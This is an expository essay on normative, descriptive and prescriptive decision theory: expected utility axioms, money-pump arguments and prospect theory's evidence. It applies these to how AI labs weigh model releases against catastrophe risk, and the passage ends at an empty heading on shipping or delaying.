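# Descriptive and normative decision theory in judging how AI labs decide under uncertainty

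## Three kinds of decision theory, and how AI labs are judged by them

Decision theory is the study of how agents choose between options when they are unsure what each will lead to. It began with a gambling problem that Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat discussed in letters in 1654, and economists, psychologists and philosophers now work on it for different purposes. Its central theory is expected utility theory, under which a consistent agent picks the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky showed in the 1970s that people regularly choose otherwise.

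AI labs, the companies that build the most capable AI systems, also choose under uncertainty. Before a release, nobody at the lab knows exactly how much harm the model could do, how well the safeguards will hold, or what a rival is about to release. Outsiders who judge these choices need some idea of how decision makers behave or how they should behave, and a judgement can go wrong when someone uses one idea in place of the other.

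### Normative, descriptive, prescriptive

Writers on decisions had long distinguished how people should decide from how they do decide. In *Descriptive, Normative, and Prescriptive Interactions in Decision Making* (1988), Bell, Raiffa and Tversky added a third category because they wanted to help actual people choose better and found that this work didn't fit either of the first two.

A normative theory concerns how a rational agent ought to choose. The agent is idealised, and has no anxieties, limits on attention or trouble with arithmetic. Theorists start from axioms such as transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C) and work out what follows. A descriptive theory concerns how people or organisations actually choose, including their habits, confusions and changes of mind. Prescriptive advice helps real, limited decision makers choose better. The right advice depends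 on the person, and Bell and colleagues allow that some people are best advised to keep choosing as they already do.

A medical example from the same chapter shows the difference. Barbara McNeil and colleagues asked patients, graduate students and physicians to imagine they had lung cancer and choose between two treatments. Of 100 people who have treatment A, 10 die during treatment, 30 are dead by the end of the first year and 62 by the end of the fifth. Of 100 who have treatment B, none die during treatment, 21 are dead by the end of the first year and 74 by the end of the fifth. Among respondents who saw these outcomes as numbers of deaths, 61% chose B, compared with 37% of those who saw the same outcomes as numbers of survivors.

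Normative theory doesn't favour A or B here, because the choice depends on how much a person minds an early death compared with a shorter life. It does rule out switching between them when the wording changes. Both wordings describe the same outcomes with the same probabilities, so a rational agent ranks the treatments the same way under either. For a descriptive theorist, the switch is the finding, and a theory of patients' choices that doesn't allow for it is a poor one.

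An adviser has a harder time, because any wording she uses to give the patient the figures may influence the choice. She could use both the survival and the mortality wording, but when McNeil and colleagues tried this, the answers were close to those for the mortality wording alone, perhaps because people pay more attention to deaths. Most people who saw that they had contradicted themselves were willing to change an answer, but did not know which.

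Bell and colleagues then try to do better for an imaginary patient, Ms Jones. They sort the outcomes by when the patient dies and picture an urn of 100 balls, each labelled with one result for treatment A and one for treatment B. The labels can be paired so that 78 balls show the same result for both treatments. They argue that these balls cannot matter to the choice, so Ms Jones may ignore them and look at the other 22. On these, A brings 10 deaths during treatment and 12 survivals past five years, while B brings one death in the first year and 21 between the first year and the fifth. If the numbers are shifted slightly against A, the choice depends on whether she would prefer an even chance of dying during treatment or living past year five to certain death between year one and year five. If she would, she should choose A.

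This reasoning is normative and has a practical purpose, but it may still not help Ms Jones. She might ask whether she would find out what was on the other label after drawing her ball, because it would hurt to learn that B would have saved her. An adviser has to decide whether to talk her out of that regret as a confusion or accept that she is entitled to care about it. Bell and colleagues leave this open. They also concede that they have no good statistical evidence that people who do such exercises end up better off.

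They do establish that each kind of work has its own test. A descriptive model has to match observed choices, a normative model has to be an acceptable idealisation of rational choice, and prescriptive advice has to help. So the 61% and the 37% can refute a descriptive theory without affecting a normative one.

The same decision theory can serve as a standard for decisions or as a forecast of them, depending on what the person using it is trying to do. *The normative decision theory in economics*, a study of how economists understand expected utility, notes that the theory's status has been ambiguous since early in its history, with economists treating it as descriptive, as normative, and as both. *Norms and Descriptions* goes further and argues that no obvious feature of such a theory makes it one or the other.

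### Reading beliefs from choices

Philosophers also use the formula in a way that Bell and colleagues do not list. Buchak, in *Decision Theory*, calls this use interpretive. The theorist assumes that a person roughly maximises expected utility and infers from her choices what she believes and wants.

The idea goes back to Frank Ramsey, who in 1926 wanted a way to measure degrees of belief. Suppose someone wants to win a prize, doesn't otherwise care how a coin lands, and can choose whether to win on heads or on tails. If she prefers heads, she thinks heads more likely, and if she is indifferent, she thinks the two equally likely. Ramsey showed that a sufficiently rich and consistent pattern of such preferences yields both her probabilities and her values. Donald Davidson and David Lewis later developed this idea into a general account of how we make sense of other people.

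A single choice reveals much less about a person's beliefs and desires than a pattern of choices does. A person may take an umbrella because she expects rain or because she hates getting wet, and that choice alone does not show which. People are also inconsistent. Buchak imagines someone who generally takes an umbrella when the forecast gives at least a 50% chance of rain, but one day leaves it at home although she is almost certain it will rain. Nobody would conclude that she has stopped minding getting wet. Buchak proposes finding the consistent set of preferences closest to the person's actual ones, and reading her beliefs and desires from that set.

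Interpretation differs from description in how it treats lapses. If people forget their umbrellas in a predictable way, a psychologist forecasting behaviour will include the forgetting in the model, while an interpreter will leave it out because it reveals nothing about what people think of the weather.

Interpreting choices in this way faces two difficulties, and both matter when the person being interpreted runs a company. The first is working out how the chooser sees the options. Buchak borrows from the philosopher John Broome the case of Maurice, who prefers sightseeing in Rome to mountaineering, and staying at home to Rome, yet prefers mountaineering to staying at home. His preferences seem intransitive, but he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when the alternative is mountaineering, and redescribing his options to include this removes the inconsistency. However, an interpreter with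 unlimited freedom to redescribe options can make any conduct look consistent, and then learns nothing from it. The second difficulty is that preferences can change with the wording of the options, as in McNeil's findings, and there may then be no stable belief or desire to recover.

### Two mistakes

In *Toward a positive theory of consumer choice*, the economist Richard Thaler (1980) argued that economists mispredict behaviour when they use a normative theory as a descriptive one. ("Positive" is the older word in economics for descriptive.) The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2017) awarded him the Nobel prize in economics, and its background paper traced his programme of bringing psychology into economics back to this article.

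Thaler's favourite evidence was stories, some of which he retold in the Nobel lecture that Chicago Booth published. Richard Rosett, who chaired his economics department, drank old bottles of wine that he could have sold for $100 each, but refused to pay more than $30 for a bottle. On the standard theory, a bottle is worth either more or less than $100 to him, so he should have been willing either to buy or to sell at that price. Another friend and Thaler stayed at home in a snowstorm and wasted a pair of free basketball tickets. The friend remarked that they would have gone if they had paid for the tickets, even though the money would have been gone whether or not they went.

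Thaler argued that people's errors run in one direction, which a psychologist can predict. Random errors would matter little to an economist because they cancel out on average. Thaler still accepted the normative theory and taught his business students to maximise expected utility, but he did not assume that anyone does so.

Economists could reply with an argument Milton Friedman had made in 1953, that an expert billiard player makes shots as if he knew the geometry, and that a theory should be judged by its predictions. Economists who use as-if models of this kind aim to predict choices and don't claim that anyone performs the calculations. Thaler (2016), in *Behavioral Economics*, answers that the example favours Friedman because experts at a manageable task may come close to the optimum, as may ordinary adults at noughts and crosses. But even chess grandmasters don't play perfectly, since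 if they did, all their games would have the same result. It also doesn't help much to argue that people take more care when the stakes are high and improve with practice, because high stakes and frequent practice seldom go together. People buy milk twice a week and get good at it, but they choose a career or save for retirement about once. AI labs have had plenty of practice at releasing models, but none with the kind of catastrophe that their safety rules exist to prevent.

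Still, Friedman's defence has some merit. Bell and colleagues describe how economists use utility maximisation as a first approximation to real behaviour. They argue that if people strayed far from it, others would exploit them, they would learn, and the market would settle near the predicted result. This argument is sometimes good, and because it is about a particular market, somebody can check it. A norm can therefore be used to predict, but it is a mistake to treat it as a description by assuming without evidence that a decision maker chooses as the normative theory requires.

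The opposite mistake is to conclude that the standard is wrong because people commonly depart from it. Elqayam and Evans object to this step in the psychology of reasoning in *Subtracting “ought” from “is”* (2011). They argue that evidence about how people think can be used to choose between two descriptive theories, but not between two norms. If every lab cut short its safety tests whenever a rival was close to a release, an observer could predict fairly well what the next lab would do, but would still have learned nothing about whether it was sensible.

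Not everyone accepts that this is a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) recounts that the French economist Maurice Allais found that many people choose between lotteries in a way that expected utility theory forbids. He took this as evidence against the theory as a norm, provided that these people were otherwise rational. At a symposium in Paris in 1952, he caught Leonard Savage, one of the theory's founders, making the forbidden choice. On reflection, Savage decided that he had made an error similar to contradicting himself, so he kept the theory and changed his choice. The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen later went further than Allais and held that no experiment could ever show human beings to be irrational.

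Savage's response suggests testing whether people stand by a choice once they see which principle it breaks, which is more useful than counting how many people make that choice. Kenneth MacCrimmon tried something like this with business executives in 1968. They tended to correct choices that violated transitivity but held much more firmly to choices like those Allais had described. Their persistence is some reason to reconsider the principle those choices break, and a much stronger reason than the mere fact that a choice is common.

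### Who decides at a lab, and who judges

Both mistakes are easier to make about an organisation, because "the lab decided" suggests a single decision-maker. Several groups contribute to a decision, though their titles and powers differ between labs. Evaluation staff test what a new model can do. A safety team works out what the results mean and which safeguards would be enough. A responsible officer, where there is one, checks that the company follows its own safety policy. Leadership, above all the chief executive, weighs the risk against revenue and competition, and a board oversees leadership.

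AI labs decide whether to release a model, whether staff may use it inside the company first, what safeguards it needs, and whether to pause. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has written policies for some of these decisions. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company's first policy, in 2023, committed it to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer and to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. Under a 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if a model already needed stronger safeguards that were not ready, the company would act promptly to reduce the interim risk to an acceptable level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy in February 2026. The version that took effect in July, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), has sections on risk reports,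 external review and governance, and an appendix on commitments related to competitors.

People outside the labs judge these decisions in at least four ways:

- Formal race models are mathematical games in which rival developers trade safety against speed, and the modeller works out what each would do if it pursued its own payoff consistently.
- Arguments from conduct to belief start from what a lab's leaders do, such as building a technology they call dangerous, and infer how likely they think a disaster is or how much they care about it.
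- Scorecards grade labs against a list of practices that the graders expect of a responsible company.
- Outside reviews take a risk report, which is a lab's published argument about how much risk its models pose, and examine whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

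## What expected utility theory requires

Anyone who wants to hold a lab to the normative standard needs two sets of numbers: how good or bad each possible outcome would be, and how likely each outcome is under each option. The expected utility of an option A is then

EU(A) = p₁u₁ + p₂u₂ + … + pₙuₙ

where u₁ is the utility of the first possible outcome, p₁ is its probability if the decision maker chooses A, and so on for the other outcomes.

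In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, R. A. Briggs gives the example of a walker who thinks there is a 60% chance of rain. Taking an umbrella has a utility of 5 whatever the weather. Leaving it behind has a utility of 0 if it rains and 10 if it doesn't, for an expected utility of 4, so the walker should take the umbrella. If the utilities were instead 4 with the umbrella, 2 without it in rain and 8 without it in dry weather, the outcomes would rank in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, 4.4 against 4. Applying the theory therefore requires knowing how much a decision maker prefers one outcome to another, as well as how they rank them.

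These utilities aren't amounts of money. Pascal's original rule did use money, and Daniel Bernoulli objected to it in 1738. A ticket with an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing pays 10,000 ducats on average. A rich man might sensibly buy it for 9,000, but a pauper would be foolish to do so. Bernoulli argued that this is because an extra ducat matters less to someone who already has many.

### The four axioms

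Few people can tell by introspection that one outcome is worth 5 to them and another 10. In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern avoided this problem by deriving utilities from preferences between lotteries. Steele and Stefánsson (2025), in the Stanford Encyclopedia's *Decision Theory*, give the example of a traveller who likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. She chooses between Bangkok for certain and a lottery between the other two cities, and the chance of Cardiff is raised until she doesn't mind which she gets. If she reaches that point when the chance of Cardiff is 75%, and Amsterdam is assigned a utility of 0 and Cardiff 1, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75.

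The method works only if her preferences are orderly enough, and the axioms spell out what "enough" means.

Completeness requires that, for any two options, the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Someone choosing between teaching two more people to read and helping two more people live to sixty may have no view, which is different from being indifferent. A small improvement to one option would make her prefer it if she were indifferent, but if she has no view, she will probably still have none after the improvement.

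People can violate transitivity without being obviously foolish. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) imagines a coffee drinker who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three. In those cases she prefers less sugar, for her health. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three. She therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and three to one.

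Continuity requires that, for any bad, middling and good option, there is some lottery between the bad and the good that the agent finds exactly as attractive as getting the middling one for certain. Steele and Stefánsson point out that people would cross a road to pick up a ten-dollar note, at some risk of being killed by a car, even though many of them feel they would never accept any chance of death for ten dollars. For a lab, continuity means that no catastrophe is so bad that any chance of it, however small, rules out a release.

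The independence axiom requires that a preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed with the same third option in the same proportions. If a guest prefers tea to coffee, he should also prefer a 30% chance of tea to a 30% chance of coffee, with water otherwise in both cases. Bell and colleagues relied on this idea when they told Ms Jones to ignore 78 of her 100 balls. Allais's subjects violated the axiom.

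### What the theorem proves

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences satisfy these four axioms if and only if there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every lottery as the agent does. Mathematicians call this a representation theorem. The function's zero and unit are arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and Fahrenheit, so Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff could equally well have utilities of 1, 4 and 5.

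The axioms of expected utility theory don't provide a common scale for comparing one party's utilities with another's. If a release has a utility of 100 for a lab and minus 100 for the public, we can't conclude that the gains and losses cancel out unless we add such a scale.

The theorem is about whether an agent's preferences are consistent, not how the agent arrives at them. A chief executive who decides by instinct and has never heard of utility meets the standard if her preferences satisfy the axioms, while one who fills in a spreadsheet before every release fails it if his preferences change when someone rewords the column headings. Briggs adds that an observer who can describe someone as maximising expected utility can also describe the same person, with the same preferences, as having beliefs that break the laws of probability and following some other rule. That may not trouble an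 economist who wants an as-if model, but it means an observer can't use the theorem to learn what someone actually believes or how they reason.

The axioms also don't restrict the agent's aims. Buchak connects this with David Hume's remark that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the world to a scratched finger. A lab that gives no weight to harm suffered by outsiders can satisfy all four axioms, and so can a lab that cares only about that harm. An evaluator who condemns the first lab for its indifference needs a moral argument, because the indifference isn't inconsistent.

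### Where the probabilities come from

Von Neumann and Morgenstern took the probabilities as given, as a roulette player can. Steele and Stefánsson contrast the roulette player with a mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit. Even with good weather records for the region, she has to judge how far they apply to the day of her climb.

In his 1954 version of expected utility theory, Leonard Savage distinguished states of the world, which the agent doesn't control, from outcomes, which she cares about. He treated an act as a list of its outcomes, one for each state. In one of his examples, a cook must decide whether to break a sixth egg into an omelette without knowing if it is rotten. Breaking it leads to a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and to no omelette if it is bad.

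Savage, like Ramsey, measured belief by preferences between bets. One of his axioms, the sure-thing principle, is related to independence. It requires an agent comparing acts to ignore any state in which those acts have the same outcome. Savage proved that if an agent's preferences satisfy all his axioms, they determine exactly one set of probabilities and a utility function of the usual kind.

The probabilities in expected utility theory are the agent's own degrees of belief. The theory requires them to be consistent with one another, but not accurate. If one researcher at a lab puts the chance of a catastrophe at 0.1% and a colleague puts it at 10%, both may satisfy every axiom, and showing that either is mistaken would require evidence about the model.

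Savage's result requires the agent to have preferences among a huge range of acts, some of which nobody could perform. Briggs gives the example of an act that brings total bliss for everyone in every possible state, including those in which a meteor has wiped out humanity. The states also have to be independent of what the agent does. A smoker who is thinking of quitting can't treat "I live to eighty" as a state, because quitting makes it more likely. She has to use something like her body's susceptibility to smoke. Similarly, a lab can't treat "there is a catastrophe" as a state, but it can use "this model would cause a catastrophe if we released it", which is true or false whatever the lab decides.

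### A release decision

Suppose a lab has finished a model and can release it now or delay. Releasing it gains 100 units if all goes well and loses 2,000 if a catastrophe follows. Delaying brings a certain 50. Assume that utility is linear in these units, so that losing 2,000 is exactly twenty times as bad as gaining 100 is good. If p is the chance of a catastrophe, then

EU(release) = 100(1 − p) − 2,000p = 100 − 2,100p

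Release is better than delay when its expected utility is more than 50, which requires p to be below 50/2,100, or about 2.4%. If the catastrophe meant a loss of 20,000 units instead, the limit would be 50/20,100, or about 0.25%.

| Chance of catastrophe | Release, if the loss is 2,000 | Release, if the loss is 20,000 | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 97.9 | 79.9 | 50 |
| 1% | 79 | −101 | 50 |
| 2% | 58 | −302 | 50 |
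| 5% | −5 | −905 | 50 |

Two directors who agree that the chance of catastrophe is 1% can therefore rationally disagree about the release if one thinks a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as the other does. They might differ because one counts only the company's losses and the other counts everyone's. The 2.4% limit also depends on the value of delay. It rises to 4.8% if delay is worth nothing because a rival would take the whole market in the meantime, and falls to about 0.5% if delay is worth 90 because little would be lost by waiting.

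The chance of a catastrophe is even harder to estimate. One way would be to use a record of similar releases. If releases were independent and equally risky, a lab would need about 125 in a row without a catastrophe to rule out a chance of 2.4% at the usual 95% level of confidence, and about 1,200 to rule out 0.25%. No lab has a record like that for models as capable as the one it is about to release, so it has to rely on tests, analogies and the opinions of its staff. The staff may be able to say only that the chance is between 0.1% and 5%. With a loss of 2,000, release is much better than delay at the bottom of that range and much worse at the top. Steele and Stefánsson describe philosophers who think that evidence of this kind doesn't justify any single probability. They also discuss the problem that the decision maker may have left out an important outcome because she has never thought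 of it, which no estimate of p can fix.

The formula can still be useful when the numbers are rough, because it shows which of them matter. It also applies to deciding whether to find out more. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that someone who maximises expected utility will never turn down free evidence that might bear on her choice. Suppose the lab thinks the chance of a catastrophe is 2% and the loss would be 2,000. Releasing at once is worth 58, compared with 50 for delaying. Now suppose a quick and perfect test could show whether this model would cause the catastrophe. With the test, the lab has a 98% chance of releasing safely and gaining 100, and a 2% chance of delaying and gaining 50. That plan is worth 99, so the lab should be willing to give up as much as 41 units for the test. Real tests are worth less because they are slow and imperfect, but a lab that compares only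 "release" with "delay" may overlook the best option.

### Why obey the axioms?

The older defence of maximising expected utility is that it gives the best results in the long run. By the law of large numbers, someone who takes the same gamble many times will almost certainly average a gain close to the gamble's expected value. A casino therefore has good reason to go by expected values.

The long-run argument for maximizing expected utility is much weaker for a lab. It assumes that the gambles are numerous, alike and independent, and that the gains add up. Briggs objects that many choices come up a few times at most, and that even repeated choices can affect one another. For instance, when one course of antibiotics fails, the next is more likely to fail too, because resistant bacteria have had a chance to spread. AI models can similarly share flaws when a lab reuses data, training methods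 and safeguards from one model to the next.

A catastrophe may also end the series of releases. Suppose a lab makes fifty independent releases, each with a 98% chance of gaining 100 and a 2% chance of a catastrophe that loses 2,000, so that each has an expected utility of 58. The chance of at least one catastrophe is about 64%. If the lab could absorb the loss and carry on indefinitely, its average gain would settle near 58. But if the catastrophe destroys the company, or much more than the company, no later releases can make up for it. A lab that makes such a choice only once cannot get 58, because it either gains 100 or loses 2,000.

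According to Buchak, arguments of this kind have fallen out of favour, and defenders of the theory now argue for the axioms directly. Their best-known argument is that anyone who violates the axioms can be exploited through a series of trades. Gustafsson illustrates it with a professor in 1955 who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. She prefers this to a less prestigious associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000. But she prefers the assistant professorship to the full one because it pays so much more. A corrupt dean lets her swap the full professorship for the assistant one, then the assistant for the associate, then the associate for the full, charging $20 each time. She ends up with the contract she started with and is $60 poorer. Philosophers call someone in her position a money pump. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) cites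 research which found that language models with intransitive preferences can be exploited in this way.

If the professor knows that the dean will make three offers, she can stop after the first swap, with the assistant professorship, which she prefers to her original contract. Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean first asks for $20 to let her keep the full professorship. If she refuses, he offers her the associate post, and if she refuses that too, the assistant post. She reasons backwards. She would accept the last offer because she prefers the assistant post to the full professorship. Refusing the associate post would thus leave her with the assistant post, which she likes less, so she would accept the associate post. If she doesn't pay now, she will therefore end up as an associate professor, and she would rather be a full professor with $20 less. So she pays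 $20 to keep the full professorship, which she could have kept for nothing by refusing three times.

This version works even if the professor looks ahead, but it still assumes that at each step she considers only the options that are still open. A resolute chooser might decide at the start to refuse every offer and then stick to her plan. Steele and Stefánsson doubt that this makes sense, because she would be choosing against her own preferences when the time came, and if she values keeping to her plans, her preferences should already reflect that. The economist Peter Hammond argued for expected utility without using the dean example. He showed that only an agent who satisfies the theory can count on carrying out whichever plan looks best at the outset, but his argument depends on a similar assumption.

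Gustafsson needs further assumptions for the other axioms. His argument for full transitivity assumes completeness, and his argument for the form of independence that the theorem requires assumes both completeness and transitivity. Thornley complains in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) that writers on AI safety often overlook these extra steps. They cite theorems that supposedly prove that any agent who can't be described as maximising expected utility is liable to choose a strategy worse than another available one. Thornley argues that no such theorems exist, and notes that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem contains no reference to exploitation. Anyone who rejects one of the extra assumptions can turn to the theories surveyed in the Stanford Encyclopedia's entry on rivals to expected utility (2022), some of which allow for risk aversion or imprecise probabilities.

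Gustafsson admits that his argument for continuity is only close to a money pump. It works on an agent who will pay a fixed sum for any chance of some supreme prize, however small. An exploiter can make the chance as tiny as he likes, so she is almost certain to pay and get nothing. But she might win, so unlike the professor, she isn't certain to lose. The opposite case is a lab leader who would give up any amount of profit to remove any chance of human extinction. She also violates continuity, and neither the 2.4% limit nor any other applies to her. Nobody has a money pump that proves her irrational. Her difficulty is practical, because if releasing and delaying both carry some chance of extinction, she has to choose whichever carries less, however slight the difference and whatever else is at stake.

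## How people depart from expected utility: prospect theory and its evidence

Maurice Allais used enormous prizes in the problem he published in 1953. Kahneman and Tversky (1979), in *Prospect Theory*, gave 72 people a version with smaller prizes, though the sums were still substantial for a typical family, which took home about 3,000 Israeli pounds a month. In one choice, people could have 2,400 pounds for certain or a gamble that paid 2,500 with probability 0.33, 2,400 with probability 0.66 and nothing with probability 0.01, and 82% chose the certain 2,400. In the other, they could have a 0.33 chance of 2,500 or a 0.34 chance of 2,400, and 83% chose the gamble on 2,500.

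An urn of 100 balls, like the one Bell and colleagues imagined, shows why these answers conflict. In the choice with the certain prize, 66 of the balls pay 2,400 whichever option a person takes. In the other choice, the same 66 balls pay nothing under either option. For the remaining 34 balls, both choices offer either 2,400 on all 34 or 2,500 on 33 and nothing on the last. Someone who obeys the independence axiom ignores the 66 balls and chooses the same way both times. Yet 61% of the respondents took the 2,400 when it was certain and the chance of 2,500 in the other choice.

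No utility function fits those answers. Set u(0) = 0. A person who prefers the certain prize has

u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500) + 0.66u(2,400)

and therefore 0.34u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500). Her other answer requires the opposite inequality. It makes no difference how cautious she is, because caution about money only changes the shape of u.

Kahneman and Tversky also used a simpler pair of questions. Of 95 people, 80% preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000. When both chances were a quarter as large, 65% of the same group preferred the 20% chance of 4,000 to the 25% chance of 3,000. The same pattern appeared when the prizes were trips instead of money. In another group, of 72 people, 78% preferred a certain one-week tour of England to a 50% chance of a three-week tour of England, France and Italy, but 67% preferred a 5% chance of the long tour to a 10% chance of the short one. Kahneman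 and Tversky called people's tendency to give extra weight to a sure outcome the certainty effect.

All these questions were hypothetical, and the respondents were students and university staff. Kahneman and Tversky acknowledged the weakness but thought the alternatives were worse, since nobody can measure the probabilities and utilities in real decisions precisely enough, and laboratory gambles for real money usually involve tiny stakes. They later found the certainty effect in groups where one participant in ten played for real money.

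The effect also appears when people aren't told the probabilities. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) asked 156 money managers to choose between prizes that depended on how far the Dow Jones index would move by the next day. The managers had to judge the chances themselves, as a lab must before a release, and 53% of them violated the independence axiom in the way Allais had described.

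### Gains and losses

Kahneman and Tversky then turned the prizes into losses. The table shows how many people chose the larger, less likely amount when they stood to win it and when they stood to lose it. The top two rows each had 95 respondents, and the bottom two each had 66.

| Larger amount | Smaller amount | Chose the larger as a gain | Chose the larger as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 with probability 0.8 | 3,000 for certain | 20% | 92% |
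| 4,000 with probability 0.2 | 3,000 with probability 0.25 | 65% | 42% |
| 6,000 with probability 0.45 | 3,000 with probability 0.9 | 14% | 92% |
| 6,000 with probability 0.001 | 3,000 with probability 0.002 | 73% | 30% |

The majority preference switches in every row, though the 42% is too close to half to be strong evidence in a sample of this size. Kahneman and Tversky called this the reflection effect. When the choice was between a certain loss of 3,000 and a gamble with an average loss of 3,200, 92% took the gamble, even though it had the larger average loss and the more variable outcome. This rules out a general dislike of variability as the explanation of the certainty effect.

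People treat gains and losses differently even when, unlike in the previous questions, no outcome would leave them poorer than they started. Kahneman and Tversky told 70 people to imagine receiving 1,000 in addition to what they owned, and then choosing between another 500 for certain and an even chance of another 1,000 or nothing. They told 68 others to imagine receiving 2,000, and then choosing between losing 500 for certain and an even chance of losing 1,000 or nothing. Both groups faced the same choice between ending up 1,500 richer for certain and having an even chance of ending up 1,000 or 2,000 richer. In the first group, 84% took the certain amount, but in the second, 69% took the gamble. Feelings about becoming poorer can't explain this difference.

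People had apparently ignored the bonus and considered only what came next. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that people value changes, which they count as gains or losses from a reference point, the level they treat as neutral.

Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, shifted the reference point by changing only the wording. They asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 students read that the first programme would save 200 people, and that the second had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72% chose the certain option. Another 155 students read that 400 people would die under the first programme, and that under the second there was a one-third chance that nobody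 would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. Only 22% of them chose the certain option, although "200 saved" and "400 dead" describe the same result. University staff and physicians showed the same reversal.

Considering gains and losses separately can lose people money. In the same paper, 150 people made two decisions side by side. One was between a certain gain of $240 and a 25% chance of gaining $1,000. The other was between a certain loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people, 73%, chose the certain gain and the risky loss, which together amount to a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. Only 3% chose the opposite combination, which amounts to a 25% chance of winning $250 and a 75% chance of losing $750, and so is $10 better whatever happens. In a further group, with smaller sums and real payments, 60% still chose the worse combination. When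 Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people the combined odds and amounts, all 86 chose the better combination.

### The value and weighting functions

Prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's descriptive theory of such choices, divides each one into two stages. People first simplify the options and settle on a reference point, then evaluate the simplified options. The second stage resembles expected utility, except that a value function v of gains and losses replaces the utility of final outcomes, and a weighting function w replaces the probabilities.

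In the 1979 version, w transformed each probability separately. That caused trouble, because with some combinations of outcomes a person could prefer an option that was plainly worse. The 1992 version avoids this by ranking the outcomes and transforming the probability of doing at least as well, or at least as badly, as each of them. For an option with one possible gain x, of probability p, and one possible loss y, of probability q, the calculation is still short:

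V = w⁺(p)v(x) + w⁻(q)v(y)

An option without a loss has only the left-hand term, and an option without a gain only the right-hand one.

To estimate the functions, Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford for three one-hour sessions each. A computer showed a gamble, such as a 25% chance of $150 and a 75% chance of $50, beside a series of certain amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. The point at which she switched gave the gamble's cash value to her. With the median estimates, the value function is

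v(x) = x^0.88 for gains

v(x) = −2.25(−x)^0.88 for losses

Because the exponent of 0.88 is below 1, each extra unit won or lost matters a little less than the one before. This makes people somewhat cautious with gains and somewhat daring with losses, since losing 200 feels less than twice as bad as losing 100. The factor of 2.25 represents loss aversion, meaning that a loss weighs more than twice as much as a gain of the same size. Students wanted a possible win of $202 before they would accept a bet with an even chance of losing $100.

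The weighting function for gains is

w⁺(p) = p^0.61 / (p^0.61 + (1 − p)^0.61)^(1/0.61)

The function for losses, w⁻, has 0.69 in place of 0.61. The formula has no deeper justification. Tversky and Kahneman chose it because it has a single parameter and fitted their data well for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95. It gives these weights:

| Stated probability | Weight for a gain | Weight for a loss |
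|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.055 | 0.040 |
| 0.1 | 0.186 | 0.170 |
| 0.5 | 0.421 | 0.454 |
| 0.9 | 0.712 | 0.775 |
| 0.99 | 0.912 | 0.945 |

People give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little, so a change of one percentage point matters most near 0 and near 1. These weights are not beliefs, since a student who gives a fair coin's chance of heads a weight of 0.42 still knows that it lands heads half the time.

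Richard Zeckhauser illustrated the same point with Russian roulette. Most people forced to play would pay more to remove the only bullet than to reduce the bullets from four to three, although both purchases cut the chance of death by the same amount, one chance in six. Paul Slovic, Baruch Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein found a similar preference for a milder risk when they asked people about a vaccine that would lower their chance of catching a disease from 20% to 10%. People liked the vaccine better when it was described as giving complete protection against one of two equally common strains than when it was said to work half the time. A lab's leaders might similarly overvalue a safeguard that eliminates one kind of misuse, compared with one that reduces the total risk by as much without eliminating any kind.

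The two functions together produce what Tversky and Kahneman called the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes. These are the median cash values that the students put on a chance of winning or losing $100:

| | Winning $100 | Losing $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% chance | Worth $14, so people seek risk | As bad as losing $8, so people avoid risk |
| 95% chance | Worth $78, so people avoid risk | As bad as losing $84, so people seek risk |

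On average, the gambles in the top row are worth $5 and −$5, and those in the bottom row $95 and −$95. People pay too much for lottery tickets and insurance because they give small chances too much weight. They also give up a lot to make a likely gain certain, and they gamble to avoid a likely loss. Of the 25 students, 22 showed all four parts of the pattern.

Some of these departures persist when the stakes are larger. Tversky and Kahneman cite experiments in Beijing by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata, whose subjects could earn about three months' income in a session. The subjects still valued a 5% chance of a prize at around three times its average payoff. But they showed little of the caution about likely gains that prospect theory predicts, perhaps because the experimenters asked for selling prices, which tend to be high.

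Prospect theory is least useful for very small probabilities, which matter a great deal in AI safety. Tversky and Kahneman warn that people may either greatly overweight such a probability or neglect it altogether, and they don't offer a rule for predicting which. Suppose a safety team tells its chief executive that a release has a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe. If we extend the theory's formula that far, it predicts that the executive will give the 0.1% a weight of nearly 1%. But the executive may instead treat it as zero, and the theory is compatible with both responses.

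### Shipping or delaying

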